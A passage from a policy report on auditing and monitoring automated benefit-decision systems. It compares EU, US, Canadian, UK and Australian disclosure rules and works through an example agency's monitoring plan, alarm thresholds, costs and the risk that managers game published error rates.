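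These figures come from the organisations themselves, so they have the same weakness as California's inventory. A survey of AI can also miss harmful software that isn't AI. DUO's profile was a simple formula with three criteria, and Algorithm Audit said it did not count as AI.

Guidance has not solved the problem. In October 2026, Gemeente.nu, a news site for Dutch municipalities, reported in *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* that the government's framework for algorithms was often unknown or too complex, that entries in the register were incomplete, and that algorithms bought from suppliers were a blind spot.

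The Court's newest report, from 2 December 2026, found that the registers that supply data to public services were insufficiently protected against disruption and misuse (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Rijksoverheid beschermt persoonlijke data Nederlandse burgers en bedrijven onvoldoende*, 2026). The finding is about security rather than algorithms, but a system that reads a corrupted register can make wrongful decisions even if all its rules are lawful.

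In the UK, the National Audit Office found that HMRC had moved its employment check without formally assessing the risk. Such audits are good at finding missing controls, but they can't measure an error rate unless somebody also decides cases again. Managers may ignore even a measured rise in errors. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Operational management in central government* includes the headline "No response to hike in errors at Employee Insurance Agency".

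### How often to audit, and who should do it

The interval between audits should depend on how fast the margin can shrink and how long auditors take to report. If auditors measure the example agency's error rate once a year and take two quarters to report, managers will learn in quarter 6 that the rate was 4% in quarter 4. By then, it will have reached the limit. If auditors measure the rate every half-year and report within a quarter, managers will learn this in quarter 5, when half a percentage point of the margin remains.

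Different kinds of audit need different schedules. Reference cases take little effort to run once lawyers have written them, so the agency can use them after every change. It should trace the affected rules whenever the law changes, and compare groups at least once a year.

Internal auditors are well placed to do this routine work. They can test a change before it goes live, they may already have access to personal data, and they know which instructions staff actually follow. But they often share the agency's assumptions, and managers may choose their questions. DUO's 2019 check was right about direct discrimination, but nobody asked about indirect discrimination.

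Even an outside firm has a reason to avoid embarrassing the client if it hopes for another contract. While Accenture was helping to assess California's fraud tools, the governor's 2022–23 budget proposed rehiring it to advise the same department on preventing fraud. That doesn't show that Accenture's work was biased.

Outside auditors are more likely to ask unwelcome questions, but they often arrive late and see less than insiders do. DUO commissioned Algorithm Audit's first report and supplied the documents for it, and the auditors could not verify that they had received everything. Holstege and colleagues note that auditors often have restricted access to data and that the law does not always require disclosure of audit reports. Laws also differ on whether audits must be independent. New York City has required independent audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, while the EU's AI Act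 relies mainly on companies and agencies to assess themselves.

In the DUO case, journalists with almost no access raised the right question, but answering it required DUO's files and the statistics office's records. A sensible arrangement would have internal auditors run the regular tests, while an audit office funded by parliament would choose the standards, repeat some of the tests and report the results to parliament. The managers who run the system should not be able to choose the outside auditor or withhold the findings. California's law lets the department keep details of its fraud tools confidential. That is reasonable for the exact rules behind a score, but it is much harder to see how a fraudster could exploit the number of genuine claimants whose payments the department had stopped.

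## What public agencies must monitor and publish

An agency could run all of these audits and keep the results to itself. The main laws and policies on automated decisions oblige agencies to monitor their systems or to disclose that they use them. None obliges an agency to publish the share of its refusals that were wrongful. This is how seven of them stand in December 2026:

| Rule | Must anyone measure an error rate? | Must anyone publish it? | Does it apply only after an incident? |
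|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (agencies) | No, only monitor the system | No | No, except for its duty to report incidents |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 (suppliers) | Performance data, but no set measure | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (suppliers) | No | No | Yes |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Ongoing monitoring, but no set measure | No | No |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Monitoring of outcomes, but no set measure | Only general information on effectiveness | No |
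| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | No, only describe performance | Only what the department chooses to enter | No |
| Australia's new privacy rule | No | No | No |

Older benefit programmes go further than any of these. The US government publishes error rates for SNAP payments and for SNAP denials, whatever software the states use, so publication is feasible.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves a listed purpose, such as deciding who gets public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an agency that uses such a system to monitor it according to the supplier's instructions. If the agency has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the supplier and the regulator, and suspend the system.

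The duty to suspend depends on what the agency knows. An agency that finds 20 wrongful refusals in a sample of 400 has a reason to suspend its system, but it could have said it had no reason if it had never taken the sample. Unless the Act also requires agencies to measure error rates, it gives managers who want to keep a system running a motive not to look for errors.

The agency must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The example agency takes 18 months to reach its limit. If it kept logs for only the minimum period, it would delete those from launch long before anyone needed them to find out what had changed.

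The European Commission's *Article 72* requires suppliers to collect performance data throughout a system's life and check that the system still meets the Act's technical requirements. These include a stated level of accuracy, but accuracy barely changes as the example agency's error margin disappears. The original Act required the Commission to write a binding template for suppliers' monitoring plans. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so each supplier will largely decide what to measure.

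The European Commission's *Article 73* applies only once something has gone wrong. A supplier must report a serious incident to the regulator within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, or within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so some wrongful refusals might qualify. But hardly anyone notices 12 or 13 extra wrongful refusals a quarter, so the reporting deadline may never start.

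The European Commission (2025) argued in draft guidance that incident reports let regulators act in time and build public trust. Under Article 73, the reports go to regulators and the Commission, but the article does not require anyone to publish them. The guidance was due by August 2025, but Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed it as a draft after the July 2026 amendments.

Those amendments also postponed the main duties. For benefit decisions, Article 26 and the rules that define high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Articles 72 and 73 formally took effect in August 2026, but they cover only high-risk systems, so they have no practical effect until the definition applies.

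A public authority whose system is already running by December 2027 has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly. If the example agency launched its system in January 2027, it would reach its limit in mid-2028, two years before that deadline. A new benefits law, a change in who applies or a decline in reviewers' attention would not by itself bring the deadline forward.

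One of the European Union's amendments makes measurement easier. Agencies may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if no other data would be adequate, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The Dutch student finance agency, which had no data on students' origin, could have used this power. But the amendment only permits such processing, and explicitly creates no duty to look for bias.

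### Rules in other countries

The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI in federal agencies, including AI that affects people's access to government services. Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* lists seven minimum practices, among them testing before launch, an impact assessment and ongoing monitoring. Agencies had 365 days to document that they complied, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* adds that agencies must stop using AI that does not comply and must publicly report any waivers.

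Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, calls such memoranda "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into structures and procedures. M-25-21 goes no further than procedures, so even perfect paperwork would show only that an agency monitors its system, not what the monitoring found. The memorandum also does not bind the states, which decide claims for unemployment benefits and SNAP.

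Canada's directive comes closest to requiring agencies to publish results. Departments must monitor outcomes on a schedule and publish information on how well a system meets the programme's objectives. The directive doesn't specify which measures to use, so a department could publish faster processing times and leave out wrongful refusals.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form that departments fill in and publish for each tool. It includes a field for the model's performance, but the department decides what to put there. The form became mandatory across government in 2024 through guidance rather than law.

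From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act, including federal agencies, will have to disclose in their privacy policies any software that makes, or largely determines, decisions with serious effects on people. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, they must also describe the types of decisions and personal information involved. These disclosures will let a claimant find out that software helped to refuse a claim, but not how often such refusals are wrong.

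### What agencies disclose in practice

Many agencies do not meet even these modest requirements. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions. Freedom of information law already requires them to publish the rules and practices they use in making decisions. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, released in January 2026, reports these results:

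| What the agency's published information contained | Agencies |
|---|---|
| A statement that it automates decisions | 4 |
| A mention of automation, but no confirmation that it uses it | 9 |
| No mention | 10 |
| A policy or guidelines on automated decisions | 0 |

An agency may have the authority to automate decisions without doing so, and the reviewers did not ask the agencies, so these figures do not show that 19 agencies were hiding something. The reviewers did look for outside evidence, such as news articles, which according to the summary pointed to undisclosed use at two agencies, although the detailed results mark three. For the others, as with California's first inventory, a missing disclosure could mean that there was no system or that nobody had listed it.

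One regulator stated on its website that it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight. The OAIC found that the regulator used software to calculate fees automatically. The statement may have been true, since a fee calculator need not be AI, but a reader would probably have concluded that the regulator automated nothing.

The four agencies that disclosed their use included Services Australia, whose officers took part in the unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments, and the health department, which ran the aged care tool that the Ombudsman criticised. Disclosing that a system exists is a reasonable first step, but these cases suggest it does little to show whether the system works.

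Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had a separate duty to publish statements on their use of AI. Johnson (2026), in *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting*, reports that researchers at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society could find no statement for 30 bodies that might be covered. The agency in charge of the policy considers some of these bodies exempt, so fewer than 30 broke the rule. The researchers also found statements that omitted required items. They recommended a single public list of statements, consequences for agencies that do not comply, and a standard that agencies could not satisfy with empty wording.

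According to Trendall, UK departments had published 125 algorithmic records by April 2026, all but nine of them since the start of 2025. Twelve came from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). One of these, published in December 2025, covers the model that scores requests for Universal Credit advances. DWP had been using that model for over four years by then.

DWP withheld 17 fields of that record, citing an exemption for information that could hamper crime prevention. They include the model's name, its design, how often DWP uses it, and whether its training data is complete and representative. In the performance field, DWP described the model's effectiveness, savings and payment delays but gave no error rate. DWP also promised in the record to retrain the model after "a significant reduction in performance", but didn't define "significant", so nobody outside DWP can tell whether such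 a reduction has occurred.

### The case for secrecy

DWP says the withheld details could help people to defraud it. This concern is serious because fraudsters quickly found the weaknesses after DWP started taking requests for advances online. According to Trendall, the National Audit Office reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in the first 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. A fraudster who knew which details raised a claim's score, and where the cut-off was, could adjust a false claim to stay below it.

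If an agency reports that 4% of its refusals are wrongful, the figure does not help anyone get a false claim approved. It may encourage more people to appeal, which takes up the agency's time, but some of them will be people it wrongly refused.

Some figures fall between these two. If DWP revealed that its model flagged only one request in 100, fraudsters might think they were unlikely to be caught. But DWP has already told MPs that staff reject about 2,300 flagged requests a year, which is under 0.2% of the number of advances it pays. Flag rates for different groups can also help fraudsters. DWP's fairness assessment showed that the model flagged people who reported an illness only about a third as often as others, which could tempt a fraudster to invent one. DWP published that figure anyway, presumably because it thought the risk was small or worth taking.

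Secrecy is much harder to defend for rules that decide entitlement than for rules that detect fraud. An income limit, for example, is law, and claimants need to know it. Australia's Freedom of Information Act protects people from harm caused by an unpublished rule if they could lawfully have avoided that harm had they known the rule.

Publication could also expose individual staff. In an office with three reviewers, everyone would know who made the errors counted in the figures. The agency can avoid this by publishing only organisation-wide totals and by keeping individual near-miss reports confidential, as the US aviation scheme does.

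Suppliers have a weaker case against publishing error rates. A high rate may embarrass a company, but the refusals are the agency's own decisions and also depend on its data and staff. Publishing the rate reveals nothing about how the product works. A supplier could fairly ask the agency to explain which errors came from the supplier's software. Some companies might refuse to bid if error rates will be published, so the agency should state this requirement in the tender.

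An agency can let independent reviewers examine a detection rule without publishing it. The royal commission on Robodebt recommended making business rules and algorithms available for "independent expert scrutiny". For fraud scores, an agency could give an audit office the inputs and cut-offs, and publish how often the flags are wrong.

Someone outside the agency should also check its reasons for withholding information. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that people can challenge a refusal under the Freedom of Information Act, but have no equivalent way to challenge a gap in an algorithmic record. She also suggested that departments work out during a tool's development, rather than after years of pressure, what they can publish about it.

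### A monitoring plan for the example agency

No existing rule would tell the example agency how many refusals to re-decide or when to stop its software. This plan covers all three parts of the safety margin:

| Part of the margin | Indicator | How often | Alarm level | Who must act | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error margin | Wrongful refusals among 400 re-decided | Quarterly | Cumulative-sum total of 3 | Operations director | Find the cause within 30 days, and have staff decide the affected type of claim until it is fixed |
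| Error margin | Wrongful refusals among the same 400 | Quarterly | 20 | Chief executive | Suspend all automated refusals |
| Error margin | Reference cases | After each change to the software or the law | One wrong answer | Head of software | Stop refusals under the affected rule until every case passes |
| Error margin | Share of refusals that go to claimants with varying earnings | Monthly | 20% | Head of quality | Re-decide 100 more of that group's refusals |
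| Safeguards | Planted errors that reviewers catch, out of 25 | Quarterly | 7 or fewer | Head of review | Cut reviewers' caseloads and test again within a month |
| Recovery margin | Age of every open appeal | Weekly | 60 days | Head of appeals | Pay the claimant until the appeal ends, where the law allows |

Someone outside the operations team draws the sample and mixes in 100 approvals, so reviewers cannot assume every case was a refusal. When reviewers find a wrongful refusal, the agency pays the person who was refused and searches for others with the same problem.

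The alarm levels are a compromise between false alarms and missed breaches. If the true error rate is still 2%, a sample of 400 will almost never contain 20 or more wrongful refusals. The chance rises to about 2% at an error rate of 3%, about 18% at 4%, and slightly more than half at 5%. The agency will therefore sometimes suspend a system that is just inside its limit, which seems an acceptable mistake. It will also miss many breaches if it looks only at the latest sample, so it needs the cumulative-sum chart as well.

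The planted-error test gives an alarm when reviewers catch 7 or fewer of the 25 errors. If reviewers still catch half of planted errors on average, this will happen in about 2% of tests, or roughly once in 11 years of quarterly testing. If they now catch only a quarter, it will happen in 73% of tests.

During a suspension, the software can continue to approve claims while trained staff decide from scratch every claim it would have refused. At an hour each, 2,500 claims a quarter would take six or seven full-time staff. The agency has to arrange for these staff in advance. Otherwise, suspending the software would leave thousands of claimants waiting for a decision, and the chief executive would have a good excuse not to suspend it.

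The agency should not restart automated refusals on its own authority. The body that set the limit should first see a new sample of 400 refusals proposed by the repaired software, of which no more than 11 are wrongful. Eleven is the highest count that still rules out a rate of 5%.

### The table it would publish

Suppose the example agency drifts as usual, and each sample contains exactly the expected number of wrongful refusals. At the end of the fifth quarter, it would publish something like this:

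| Measure | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 | Alarm level or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims decided | 25,000 | 25,000 | |
| Refusals | 2,500 | 2,500 | |
| Claims still undecided after 30 days | 410 | 395 | |
| Wrongful refusals found in 400 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| Estimated wrongful share (95% interval) | 3.5% (1.9–5.8%) | 4.0% (2.3–6.4%) | 5% |
| Estimated wrongful refusals in the quarter | 88 | 100 | |
| Cumulative-sum total | 0.8 | 3.5 | 3 |
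| Wrongful grants found in 100 approvals | 1 | 2 | |
| Refusals that went to claimants with varying earnings | 13% | 12% | 20% |
| Planted errors caught, out of 25 | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Longest wait for an appeal decision | 41 days | 44 days | 60 days |
| Recorded incidents | 0 | 0 | |
| Sampled wrongful refusals already in the incident record | 0 of 14 | 0 of 16 | |

The chart has given an alarm while the estimated error rate is still a percentage point below the limit. The other rows show that reviewers are catching as many planted errors as before and that the share of refusals going to people with varying earnings is steady. The most likely causes are therefore a fault in the software or a change in the law.

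If the spread of casual work had caused the whole drift, that group's share of refusals would have reached 25% in the third quarter, and the group's alarm would have come two quarters before the chart's.

Reviewers found 30 wrongful refusals in two quarters, none of which had reached the incident record (last two rows). By the rule of three, the chance that a wrongful refusal is recorded is probably below 10%, so the zeros above are weak evidence of safety.

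The agency should publish its figures on a fixed date each quarter, whether they are good or bad, and list any changes to its software, rules, letters and definitions alongside them. It should also report what it did about each alarm, so that a reader could check in quarter 6 whether the operations director had found the cause within 30 days.

### What it would cost

A rough estimate, with invented but plausible times for each task, comes to about three and a half full-time staff:

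| Task | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Re-deciding 1,600 refusals and 400 approvals, at two hours each | 4,000 |
| A second reviewer for one case in ten | 400 |
| Building and reviewing 100 planted errors | 133 |
| Updating and running reference cases | 200 |
| An analyst, half-time | 800 |
| Total | 5,533 |

If each staff member works 1,600 hours a year and costs £50,000, the plan costs about £173,000 a year, or £1.73 per claim. At the 5% limit, the agency wrongly refuses 300 more people a year than it did at launch, so the plan costs about £580 for each of them. It would be worth the money if it prevented all 300 refusals and each claimant would otherwise have lost more than £580. It would not prevent them all, but a wrongly refused claimant could easily lose several times £580.

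Monitoring costs a small agency more per claim, because the precision of a sample depends mainly on its size, not on the number of claims. An agency with a tenth of the caseload (10,000 claims and 1,000 refusals a year) could re-decide 100 refusals a quarter, lower the chart's alarm level to 2, and still have a 74% chance of an alarm by the end of the sixth quarter. If it also re-decided 25 approvals a quarter, used a small set of reference cases and spent a few hours a week on analysis, the work would take about 1,250 hours a year and cost roughly £39,000, or £4 a claim.

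The smaller agency could drop the separate indicator for varying earnings. It could also drop the planted errors if it had only two or three reviewers, who would soon learn to recognise them. It should apply the suspension rule to its last four samples combined, because a single sample of 100 can too easily reach 5% by chance. It could publish once a year, which would also make it harder to identify individuals from small counts.

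A small agency should keep the random sample of uncontested refusals, the reference cases, the check on how long people wait for appeals, and the named person who must suspend the software. Several small agencies could share a team of reviewers, which would also make the reviewers more independent. An agency with only 50 refusals a quarter could re-decide all of them.

### When the published number becomes a target

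Once an error rate is public, managers have a reason to improve the number by any available means. US states did this by biasing their SNAP samples. The example agency's managers would have at least three ways to do it.

An agency could lower its published rate of wrongful refusals by changing what counts as a refusal. Suppose it is at its limit of 5%, with 125 wrongful refusals among 2,500 in a quarter. If it starts to record 1,000 abandoned applications as refusals, and reviewers find nothing wrong with them, the published rate drops to 3.6%, even though just as many people are wrongly refused. The table therefore has to include both the number of refusals and the percentage, and the agency would need to explain a sudden jump from 2,500 to 3,500.

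Agencies could also reduce their count of wrongful refusals by leaving doubtful claims undecided, so the table includes a row for undecided claims. It includes a row for wrongful grants because agencies could also reduce that count by approving every doubtful claim.

The third way is to put pressure on the reviewers. Suppose a sample contains 20 wrongful refusals, but managers persuade the reviewers to overlook eight and report only 12. An outside auditor who re-decided 40 of the 388 refusals that reviewers had passed would have a 58% chance of finding at least one of the eight. If this happened every quarter, the chance would rise to 97% within a year. The audits would take about 320 hours a year. One disputed case could be an honest disagreement, but several that all favour the agency would be a reason to check the whole sample.

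The consequences of a high error rate matter as much as the checks. States can lose tens of millions of dollars if their SNAP error rate is a fraction of a percentage point too high, which gives them a strong incentive to cheat. Under the example agency's plan, a bad quarter leads the agency to look for the cause and, at worst, to have people decide refusals instead of software. Managers may still find that embarrassing and expensive, so nobody's bonus or budget should depend on the error rate. The agency could instead judge managers on whether they completed the sample, published it on time and acted on the alarms.
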